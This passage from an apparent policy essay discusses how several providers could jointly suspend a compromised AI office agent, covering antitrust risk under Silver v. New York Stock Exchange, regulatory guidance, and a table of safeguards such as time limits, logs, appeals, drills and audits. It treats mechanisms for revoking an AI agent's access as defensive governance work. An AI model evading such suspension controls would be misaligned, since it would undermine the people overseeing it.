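The scheme still carries some antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas securities firms and refused to explain why. The US Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law because it gave the firms no notice and no chance to respond. A hub that secretly ordered five providers to cut off a customer would look similar. The scheme would be much easier to defend if each provider made its own decision, promptly gave the customer reasons,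 and allowed an appeal.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance also seems better for revocation. An exemption broad enough to cover every safety discussion could protect agreements unrelated to emergencies, whereas regulators could describe in a few pages what a lawful suspension request contains.

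### Safeguards for each objection

The figures in the table are suggestions, and providers would need to adjust them after experience with real requests.

| Objection | Safeguard | A rule for the office agent's providers |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms are false | Written triggers | Suspend only for listed actions, with evidence from two sources for any block over an hour |
| A mistake may last for days | Time limits | Lift the block unless a named person renews it |
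| Rivals or officials may abuse requests | Logs | Record every sender, reason and result where the sender can't alter them |
| The owner has had no say | Appeal | Put the firm through to a person within an hour, at any time |
| Innocent customers lose money | Compensation | Pay a fixed hourly sum from a common fund |
| Providers fear lawsuits | Liability protection | Protect brief suspensions that follow the rules |
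| Staff may freeze or believe a forger | Drills | Send a test request and a forged one every few months |
| Members judge their own conduct | Outside audit | Let independent reviewers check a random sample of blocks and refusals |

The appeal needs care because an intruder who controls the administrator's account will appeal too. Whoever handles the appeal should call the firm on a number that was on file before the incident, or ask for information that isn't in the firm's mailbox. If that fails, the provider could let the agent read invoices again but leave ordering switched off until Monday.

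Drills should test the decision to revoke as well as the software. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, and the smaller companies that hold an agent's other credentials should run them too. A useful exercise would record how long on-call staff take to suspend a harmless test agent, whether they phone the sender of the request, and how long they take to restore the agent.

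Auditors should also examine the suspension requests a provider refused. A provider that never suspends anyone will have no wrongful suspensions to report, even if it refused requests it should have granted.
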